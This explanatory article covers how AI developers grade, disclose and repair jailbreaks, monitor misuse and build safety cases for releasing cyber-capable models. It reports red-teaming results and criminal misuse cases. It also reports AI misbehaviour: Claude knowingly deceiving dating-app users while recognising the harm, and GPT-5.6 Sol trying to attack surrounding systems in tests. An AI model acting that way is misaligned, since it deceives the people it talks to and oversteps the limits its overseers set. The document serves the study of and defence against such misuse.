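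The standard severity score in software security, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10, and US government agencies long used it to set deadlines for repairs. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with one that also considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether they could automate the attack. None of Anthropic's four axes directly measures whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, though this may be the most important fact in deciding how fast to act. Graders can account for it by raising the level.

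The same article also recommends that graders consider where the model is deployed, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers. Where the model is deployed matters a great deal to a company protecting its own systems, but less when the user is a criminal, because the criminal chooses which tools to connect to the model.

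### The industry's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write it. Each axis runs from 0 to 3.

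| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
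| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum combines capability gain and scope into a severity score, and the two ease ratings into a likelihood score. It adds these scores to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and the Forum uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should make it less likely that an easy, well-known jailbreak gets a high rating when it offers attackers little, which can happen with plain addition.

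Developers can measure the top of the capability scale fairly directly by running the model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI did something like this in its CyberGym test of GPT-5.6, and by that measure the best jailbreak would have scored well below a 3 even before the repairs. But a 3 may not mean the same for every model, because some models are much more dangerous than others without their safeguards.

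The Forum also stresses that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps knock a website offline. Criminals can already buy that service on the black market, so the capability gain is zero unless the model's version is better. The developer should still deal with the jailbreak through its usual policies.

Adoption has barely begun. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. According to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, Anthropic applies the axes of its own draft to jailbreaks that outsiders report. The Forum's version could become a common standard across companies, but the objection about self-grading still applies, because the Forum's members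 make many of the models being graded.

### How outsiders report a jailbreak

Software companies have long handled reported flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows some time for a repair, and then publishes. In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such practices can help with AI safeguards.

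Some of the routine for handling software vulnerabilities transfers easily to jailbreaks. A developer can offer one address for reports, examine them in private and agree on a publication date. Fixes can reach users faster than software patches do, because the developer of a hosted model changes it on its own servers and nobody has to install an update.

Other parts of the comparison with software bugs fit less well. A software fix usually removes a particular bug, but a new classifier may block one wording of a jailbreak and miss a similar one, so publishing the details after the fix can still help attackers. Jailbreaks also work only some of the time, which makes a report harder to confirm. And the fix may block legitimate work, as it did for Fable 5's users.

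AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that the HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic opened when it brought Fable 5 back, pays nothing but lets researchers publish in coordination with the company without signing a confidentiality agreement. These terms suit academics and security firms, who benefit from publishing, more than a freelancer who would have to spend a week on a jailbreak for no pay.

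The company's rules for reporting jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction are much more restrictive than its rules for cyber jailbreaks. The difference is arguably reasonable, because defenders can learn from a published cyber jailbreak, while few people have a legitimate use for help with a biological weapon.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks and also aims to test whether the company's monitoring detects attacks. If a researcher gets through without setting off an alert, the company learns of a weakness in its safeguards and another in its monitoring. Last July, by contrast, El lado del mal noted that the bug bounty for ChatGPT still didn't accept jailbreaks.

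Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed protects the public, but it also affects the grade. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, even if a criminal could find it on their own. The Amazon technique was so simple that keeping it secret would have offered little protection. Graders should therefore ask how long another person would need to find a jailbreak, as well as who knows about it today.

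### How fast to act

In June, Anthropic said it would use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, but it specified the response only for the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. In such a case, the company will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

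The promise of immediate action applies only after confirmation, which can take time because staff have to reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other tasks and compare the results with what weaker models can do. It makes sense to start with the comparison, because a capability gain of zero is enough to determine the level. But if attackers are already causing serious damage, waiting for a complete score would be a mistake, because temporarily blocking too much does little harm by comparison.

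Other developers may need a warning too, since a technique that works on one model may work on theirs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and an update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026. A common severity scale would make such warnings more useful, but each company would still have to test the jailbreak on its own model, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new on one model could help them produce expert-level exploits with another.

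## Repairing a gap and learning from real misuse

Once a developer decides to fix a jailbreak, engineers have to close the gap without opening another or blocking many more honest users. OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests each reported jailbreak. Each stage involves several steps, and a repair can go wrong at any of them.

### Finding out what failed

The engineers start by getting the jailbreak to work again. A jailbreak that works once in 20 tries has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so someone who gives up after ten tries may dismiss a valid report. It takes 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The engineers also need to record how often it works so they can tell later whether the fix stopped it or it just happened to fail.

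Next they have to find out why it worked. The safeguards may have missed a known type of crime presented in a new way, or a new kind of harm that the training data didn't cover. The classifier may have scored the request just below the threshold for blocking. The request may have come through an interface that the classifier doesn't monitor. Or the policy may have allowed the request, in which case they need to change the policy rather than the safeguards.

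A repair based on the wrong diagnosis may do nothing. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a largely automatic system for repairing a classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of them. They compared it with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier method that retrains a classifier when incoming requests look unusual. AdaptiveGuard did fairly well on disguised requests. But on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it noticed nothing unusual and so never retrained. On one of these it scored 18.8 out of 100, against 99.1 for the final version of Sangfor's classifier. (The score, called F1, is high only if a classifier catches most harmful requests and most of its flags are correct.)

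### Gathering examples and choosing what to change

One jailbreak isn't enough data to train a classifier, so engineers collect variants or have a language model write them. Sangfor's system starts with a description of the threat and at least 30 examples, and generates about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. If the jailbreak uses role-play, the system also rewrites safe requests as role-play, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat all role-play as dangerous. For a new kind of harm, such as help with gambling, the harmless samples cover the same subject. Mislabelled samples would teach the classifier the wrong boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so a separate step checks each label against criteria written for that threat.

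The engineers also have to choose which layer to change. Adding a rule that blocks certain text or lowering a threshold can be very quick. Retraining a classifier takes longer, and training the model itself to refuse usually has to wait for a new version. But the quickest change is often the narrowest. Some gaps also have little to do with content. If an offender is using a stolen account, for example, better account security may help more than a better classifier.

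Retraining only on the classifier's mistakes can backfire. When Ming and colleagues trained a classifier only on the gambling examples it had got wrong or was unsure about, it caught 89.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. When they added some examples it already handled well, it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%.

### What a repair costs honest users

In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores 200,000 security-related requests a day, of which 200 are harmful, and blocks any request that scores at least 0.8. Thirty of the harmful requests use a newly discovered jailbreak. The developer can lower the threshold to 0.6, or retrain the classifier and keep the threshold at 0.8.

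| | Harmful requests caught (of 200) | Caught among the 30 using the new jailbreak | Legitimate requests blocked (of 199,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 160 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Lower threshold | 184 | 21 | 4,000 |
| Retrained classifier | 180 | 27 | 1,300 |

Lowering the threshold stops 24 more harmful requests but blocks 3,000 more legitimate ones, or 125 for each extra harmful request stopped. Retraining stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 300 more legitimate ones, or 15 for each. But the retrained classifier catches 153 of the 170 harmful requests that don't use the new jailbreak, down from 158 before retraining.

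Lowering the threshold can't cause that kind of loss, because any request that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.6. So in an emergency, a developer could lower the threshold immediately, then raise it again once a retrained classifier has passed its tests.

OpenAI's refusal tests for biology show a similar trade-off in real models. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of harmless prompts the model answered properly rose from 91.7% to 98.9%, but the share of severe prompts it handled safely fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Astra handled 99.8% of the severe prompts safely and lost only about one percentage point on the harmless ones. Better training can therefore improve results on one kind of prompt with little loss on the other.

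Sometimes a safeguard needs repair because it blocks too many harmless requests. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Testing it only on harmful requests would have revealed almost nothing wrong. After the repair, it caught 97.7% of harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of harmless ones.

### When a fix learns only the wording

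A fix can block every copy of the reported jailbreak while the method behind it still works. To detect this, engineers need to test the fix on variants that they kept out of training. They can't detect it by replaying the original report or from a high block rate for the reported technique, such as the 99% given for Anthropic's June classifier.

Attackers were breaking some new defences within hours of release, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks would succeed and learning to block each kind quickly. The researchers built a benchmark to measure how well defences do this. They showed several defences one successful example of each of six kinds of attack, and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones for training. They then tested the defences on new attacks of the same kinds and on modified versions that the defences had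 never seen.

The best defence was a retrained classifier that read the user's request. It cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of modified versions by 93.6%. Rules that matched patterns in the text also worked well against familiar attacks, but they lost much more of their effectiveness than the classifier did when the attacks were modified. A developer who tested only familiar attacks could have thought the two defences were much closer in effectiveness than they were.

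The generated examples cut the average success rate of attacks on the retrained classifier across both tests from 12% to about 1.3%. All the defences made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the retrained classifier added very few refusals. These results come from 2024 models and mostly short requests, so they are better evidence for the method than for how well it would stop a coding agent in 2026.

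The source of the held-back variants also matters. Suppose a language model writes 100 variants, and engineers train on 80 and test on 20. The repaired classifier may block all 20 because it has learned that model's writing patterns. If a human tester then writes 20 more using the same method and 9 get through, the second result is much closer to what a real attacker would find.

Ming and colleagues tested their repairs on attacks that they reproduced from other researchers' publications and didn't use in training. Most of the improvement carried over to these attacks. For three kinds of disguise, the final classifier scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on them, compared with between 96.2 and 97.9 on Sangfor's own traffic.

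In the fifth of six repair rounds, an extra stage of training improved the classifier's scores on all five threats it had already been trained on. But its score on the sixth, which was still new to it, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. The extra training on known attacks may have made it worse at recognising an unknown one. This doesn't always happen, since the same stage raised the score on one unseen threat in the first round.

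### Testing the old defences again

After a repair, regression tests check whether earlier protections still work. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) explains that a classifier uses the same internal weights to recognise many threats, so training it on a new one can make it worse at recognising the others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To avoid this, the paper proposes training a separate classifier for each new threat, leaving the existing ones unchanged, and using a router to choose which classifier handles each request. However, the router can still send a request to the wrong classifier.

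Sangfor instead retrains its classifier from the same starting point in every round, using the examples it has kept from all earlier rounds. The new version goes into service only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. If the classifier fails in any other way, it gets the extra stage of training and another test. People take over after two failures.

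The 5-point limit applies only to the change from one version to the next, so a classifier could lose 4 points on the same threat in each of five rounds, 20 in total, and pass every time. This didn't happen in practice. The first threat that the system repaired scored 96.7 after the first round and 96.2 after the sixth. Still, comparing each version with the best earlier score would be safer.

Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. Most repairs took about 16 hours, including two hours of human work, and those with the extra training took about 24. The company's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours for each repair by hand. The company made these comparisons itself. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so a developer whose customers run coding agents for hours would have much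 more to test.

The last step is to let the person who found the jailbreak try again. They understand the method behind its wording, so they can often tell quickly whether the fix covers that method. But they need the same configuration that customers will get, which UK AISI did not have for GPT-5.5.

### OpenAI's repairs from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's last three major releases show how a developer's repairs build up. The table combines results from the company and from UK AISI.

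| Release | What testers found | What OpenAI changed | What happened on retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours | It updated the safeguards several times | UK AISI couldn't check the final version |
| GPT-5.6 | An automated jailbreak completed 10% of test tasks, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round | It added activation classifiers, blocked more activity and fixed each reported jailbreak | The automated jailbreak fell to 0%, but UK AISI kept finding others |
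| GPT-6 Astra | Internal teams found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits | It trained the model to resist jailbreaks better, made refusals stricter for risky accounts and fixed the new jailbreaks | Old jailbreaks and their variations produced no qualifying exploit, and tests of the newest fixes continued |

OpenAI doesn't say which finding led to which change. It reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. But the model itself, without those safeguards, resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, and the AI monitor that judges its answers performed about as well as before. Most of the added protection therefore seems to have come from the new activation classifiers and a wider range of blocked requests. Some of the extra blocking affected honest users, as OpenAI acknowledged when it let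 them retry blocked prompts on a weaker model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra itself is more resistant to jailbreaks, including over longer tasks, and attributes this to new training methods. Its monitor was only about as good as GPT-5.5's. In effect, OpenAI strengthened different layers of its safeguards in different releases.

### Has attacking become harder?

Repairs can make a system harder to jailbreak even if testers find a new jailbreak after each one. Suppose a system has ten gaps, and a skilled tester would need 60 hours on average to find any particular one. If success is equally likely at any time and the gaps are independent, the tester will find the first gap after 6 hours on average. Fixing one gap raises this average to only 6 hours 40 minutes, but fixing five raises it to 12 hours and fixing nine raises it to 60. A repair may close several gaps at once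 if it stops a whole jailbreak method, or none if it stops only a particular wording.

The repairs to GPT-5.6 may therefore have been useful even though UK AISI quickly succeeded in attacking it, but there is no sign in those results that attacks had become harder. There is better evidence that Astra became harder to attack, because old jailbreaks no longer produced exploits and the model did better against unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI's own testers still found new jailbreaks, but they had inside access.

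Blocking old jailbreaks is useful even if experts can invent new ones, because most people probably reuse what they find. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) assumes this in its simulation of jailbreak use during 2023. It uses votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate which jailbreaks were popular each day, and different ones dominated at different times. Votes are only a rough guide to use, but the result suggests that a set of regression tests gradually goes out of date unless someone keeps adding to it.

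OpenAI has probably made attacks harder for people who rely on known methods, but it is much less certain how much harder attacks have become for experts. To find out, one outside team would have to attack all three releases with the same access and report how long it took to find each new method.

### Looking for misuse after release

A developer can't repair a gap it doesn't know about. Peng and colleagues assumed that developers could recognise a harmful answer after sending it to the user, and expected rapid repair to work best when one failure does little damage. Long intrusions mostly fit that condition because a developer may have time to step in, but a single working exploit for widely used software may not fit it.

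In offline monitoring, a developer examines stored conversations after the model has answered. The developer can use slower and more capable models, read a long session from the beginning and compare it with others. An investigation may start with an automated flag or a tip from outside. Anthropic, for example, uncovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary organisation.

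Investigators then look for related conversations and accounts. Anthropic uses account data and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that reach Claude through the same proxy service, which hides the real customer. Investigators can also match repeated text, since some propaganda groups reused nearly identical instruction files in hundreds of sessions.

Such links can be misleading. In one biology case, a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers looked like a single user. Blaming one person for all the activity would have been wrong, and a safeguard based on that person's supposed pattern would have treated unrelated customers' behaviour as one pattern. In its work against proxy services, Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before it acts against them.

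### Three criminal cases from 2026

Anthropic's misuse report of September 10, 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company selected notable cases rather than typical ones, and three of them show different ways safeguards can fail.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50014, stole data and threatened to leak it. One operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and other secrets. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says it detected and banned accounts linked to the group, but doesn't say what first led it to them. The safeguards may have blocked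 some activity, but they didn't stop these thefts in time.

The affiliates also stole victims' API keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activity would have appeared to come from the key's owner. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys for verified access would have stopped them sooner, unless they had also stolen the new key.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking platforms, took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. To reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, the attacker then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its API keys and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The restrictions on that model held through every attempt, but the stolen keys still gave the attacker access to released models.

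The third case, GTG-15001, involved fraud but no hacking. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented people talking to at least 25,000 real ones. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. No single conversation revealed that customers were paying to talk to a machine they believed was human, so the important evidence was in how the studio ran its business. In a few sampled conversations, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued to play its part.

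The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies and create pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with those companies and with Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps. Other developers have reported other kinds of misuse. According to Anthropic, Google published a tracker in 2026 on attempts to copy its models' abilities through large numbers of queries, and OpenAI has warned about this practice since early 2025.

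### What the cases say about the newer safeguards

The offenders in the cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and it credits Fable's stronger safeguards with greatly reducing what the model will do for attackers. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Fable was publicly available for only about two of the nine months covered and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

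Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities to train its own models. It gave up when Fable's safeguards interfered, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards thus shifted the extraction attempts to other models. A criminal could also switch to a model with weaker safeguards, particularly for work that an older model does well enough.

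### Turning cases into training and tests

Besides banning the account involved, a developer can use a well-documented case of misuse to improve its safeguards for everyone. After studying 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk offenders and extended its probes to the behaviour that distinguished them. OpenAI uses records of real cyber-related activity to build simulated environments for training and testing its models. It finds these environments much more realistic than its earlier ones, which were fully invented. It also tests its monitors on its investigators' cases.

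Developers who train a classifier on real cases need to label them carefully, because most messages in a criminal's session may be innocent. Labelling them all as harmful would teach the classifier to block ordinary programming. It is also safer to split cases into training and test sets by offender than to divide individual conversations at random. If the same offender's sessions appear in both sets, the classifier can score well by recognising that person's tools or style.

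The lessons also differ by case. GTG-50014's intrusions could provide tasks for testing a cyber classifier, and the stolen keys suggest that accounts need better checks. The dating apps call for a system that evaluates a customer's activity across thousands of conversations.

### What monitoring can't see

Offline monitoring can't cover customers who are exempt from data retention. Anthropic reports that some researchers linked to adversarial states abused such exemptions in biology, and argues that safe access to its models in that field requires keeping at least some data. Honest customers would lose some privacy as a result.

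It also gives companies considerable power to decide what counts as suspicious. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News that AI companies are in an uncomfortable position when they make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

Banned users often return. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Most criminals lack Alibaba's resources, but they can buy access from resellers who also keep many accounts ready. Stolen keys make enforcement harder still. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on other people's keys, mixing the attack traffic with the owners' own. Blocking such a key stops the attacker but also interrupts the owner's business.

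The hardest offenders to study are those whom nobody notices. A classifier trained on past cases gets better at catching similar people, so the next set of cases may contain even more of them and still miss everyone else. Ming and colleagues try to counter this by searching for conversations unlike anything in the training data. Their system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far it is from the ten most similar training examples:

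novelty score = average of (1 − similarity) over the ten nearest examples

The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, then groups similar ones together. When a group reaches 30 conversations, people review it. This can reveal a kind of harm that nobody has named yet. But it would probably miss a lone extortionist with a few long sessions, or anyone whose requests look like ordinary programming.

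A developer can also review a random sample of conversations that no safeguard flagged. This doesn't rely on past cases, but misuse is so rare that the sample has to be very large. If reviewers read 3,000 such conversations and find no crime, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 per million conversations.

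## Deciding whether the evidence supports release

Before release, a developer may have refusal rates, reports from several red teams, a list of jailbreaks it has fixed and an estimate of how often the filters will block honest users. To decide whether to release the model, it also has to estimate how much crime the safeguarded model would add and judge how much is acceptable.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to argue that the risk of misuse is tolerable. A developer can show either that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm or that safeguards keep criminals from using its capabilities. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are too good at writing exploits for the first argument, so their developers have to rely on safeguards.

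### A safety case for safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) summarises an example written with outside researchers. The full version is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm.

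The developer's main claim is that the safeguarded model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, *T*, which might be a sum of money or a number of deaths per year. To support this, the developer argues that the model could add that much harm only by helping novices along one known route, that the safeguards keep the risk from that route below *T*, and that the developer will keep them in place for as long as people can use the model. Most of the evidence is about how well the safeguards work on that route.

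To gather the evidence, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to misuse, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered per hour spent evading the safeguards, and grades the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's).

Account bans need separate treatment, because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues would leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have lost one, and add the time it takes to get another to the testers' total effort. A separate team would measure that time by trying to get past the identity checks. The result would include a delay that real criminals face and most tests leave out.

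### Turning effort into risk

The hours matter because many offenders give up if a crime takes too long. In simplified form, the model that Clymer and colleagues use is

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage when one succeeds, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The average is over the different lengths of time offenders are willing to keep trying. To find the uplift, the developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded model and subtracts the harm with no AI model available.

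Safeguards reduce *p*(*t*) by adding time. If a job takes four weeks with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards takes another eight, an offender needs twelve weeks for the same chance of success.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a crime that causes $5 million in damage when it succeeds, and evading the safeguards triples the time everything takes.

| Time the offender will spend | People | Success without AI | Success with the unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
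|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| 36 weeks | 10 | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Expected successes per year | | 1.6 | 14 | 4.1 |

The unprotected model adds 12.4 successful crimes a year, or $62 million of damage. The safeguarded one adds 2.5, or $12.5 million. If *T* is $15 million, the developer can release the model with its safeguards but not without them.

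That conclusion depends heavily on how persistent the offenders are. If 30 of them would carry on for 36 weeks and only 40 would stop after four, the safeguarded model adds 4.3 crimes, or $21.5 million, and fails. The red team's results are the same in both cases. A developer can measure jailbreaking time in a few weeks of testing, but it has to rely on expert judgement to estimate how many criminals there are and how long they would persist.

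Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think it is better than no model. Cautious guesses help only up to a point, because a developer that assumes the worst about every input will keep raising false alarms.

### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case can go out of date as soon as someone posts a new jailbreak. The imaginary developer therefore keeps its red team working after release, pays for reported jailbreaks, and watches social media and black markets for others. When the estimated risk is rising towards *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

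Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, but they tested it in a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail completely. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices need a long time to carry out the harm, so a developer that reacted within a month would have had time to spare.

### Where cybercrime strains the argument

The example fits a slow project by an amateur. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts lasting more than two weeks. The extortionist GTG-2002, by contrast, already had working methods, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates completed one intrusion in about three hours. A month's delay would be far too long for crimes like these. Clymer and colleagues leave harms this fast as an open question.

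The simulation also assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the crime. That seems doubtful for cybercrime, where offenders sell tools to one another and a well-known jailbreak could attract many new users.

The harmful requests used in testing also have to represent what criminals will ask for. Cybercrime has too many routes for a developer to test them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing malware tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If red-teamers can't unblock those, they probably can't unblock more blatant ones. This shortcut is sensible for malware, but it reveals little about fraud, because different classifiers may handle fraud.

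The calculation also leaves out benefits. A model that adds $12.5 million of crime might help defenders prevent far more, or it might add almost nothing to the tools they already have. The threshold *T* has to reflect a judgement about the size of these benefits, and a red team can't make that judgement.

### The thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers don't need this kind of argument for every model. They set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds that its member companies had in January.

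Most companies ask whether the model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out whole attacks without human help. Nearly all also treat the discovery of zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, as an important marker.

| Company and level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
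| OpenAI: Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic: threshold listed in January | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Meta: one of three | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, and Astra is the first it has rated Critical. The Forum lists one cyber threshold for Anthropic, but Anthropic now has two cyber risk tiers. The upper tier covers only models that can run whole operations.

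The two companies' labels therefore can't be compared directly. A model that finds zero-days in many hardened systems but can't run a whole operation meets OpenAI's Critical definition, yet it could belong in Anthropic's lower tier.

Companies also have to decide what words like "significant" mean. The Forum acknowledges that this takes judgement and that nobody knows which combination of test results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Its members generally look at several kinds of evidence together. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets a threshold that is easier to check. A model reaches its cyber tier if it solves half of the offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then verify the identity of anyone who wants to use the advanced cyber abilities.

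A precise threshold makes it harder for a company to justify not acting, but a dangerous model can stay below it if the challenges don't resemble real crime. Any threshold only establishes that a model needs safeguards, so the developer still has to decide how good they must be.

Anthropic has changed how it makes that decision. Its earlier scaling policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level. In the third version, Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on several developers, and it separates what the whole industry should do from what it plans to do itself. The new approach is realistic about competition, but it gives outsiders a less definite standard for judging a particular release.

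### Four decisions in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made four notable decisions between April and November, and they relied on quite different evidence.

| Decision | Main evidence cited | Who got the abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Selected defenders and makers of critical software |
| Fable 5, June | Tests by people and automated attackers, with no universal jailbreak that worked reliably on long tasks | The public got the model, with most cyber work blocked |
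| GPT-6 Astra, September | Better refusals, layered filters, and repairs to known jailbreaks | The public got the model, and a small group of testers got its advanced cyber abilities |
| Newer Anthropic models, November | The company's finding that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough | No general release for now |

Anthropic based its release decision for Mythos Preview on the model's capabilities, later explaining that models of this class had reached a level where they posed significant risks. Because it chose who could use the model, it did not have to show that its safeguards could withstand public use. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

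The case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Anthropic knew that UK AISI had a partial jailbreak and was still extending it, but released the model anyway because it judged that serious misuse would take experts days of work and that it could fix gaps quickly. thezvi defends the trade-off for ordinary users, who without the safeguards would have had to stay with Opus 4.8 because Mythos was never available to them. By the same comparison, the added risk from the release is whatever a jailbroken Fable 5 can do for criminals that Opus 4.8 can't. The government took a harsher view of the remaining risk than Anthropic did, and Fable 5 was offline within days.

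**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI had unusually concrete evidence that Astra was dangerous. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI was still running a new wave of red-teaming, so it reached this conclusion before it had all the results.

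OpenAI also had to consider harm the model might do on its own. In a test based on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This result supports the release, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards would stop an extortionist. The two risks can also lead to different decisions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

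On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is the only one of the four decisions in which a developer said that its safeguards had fallen short.

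Many reports focused on a different delay described in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The release pause, by contrast, applies to models that Anthropic could otherwise have launched. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirmed on December 3 that neither affects the models already on sale. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, is still available.

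The safety case implies that classifiers can be good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for its successor. Suppose a new model doubles every success rate in the table above and the safeguards still triple the time. The number of crimes with safeguards then rises from 4.1 to 8.2, and the uplift more than doubles, from 2.5 to 6.6, even though the safeguards are as strong as before.

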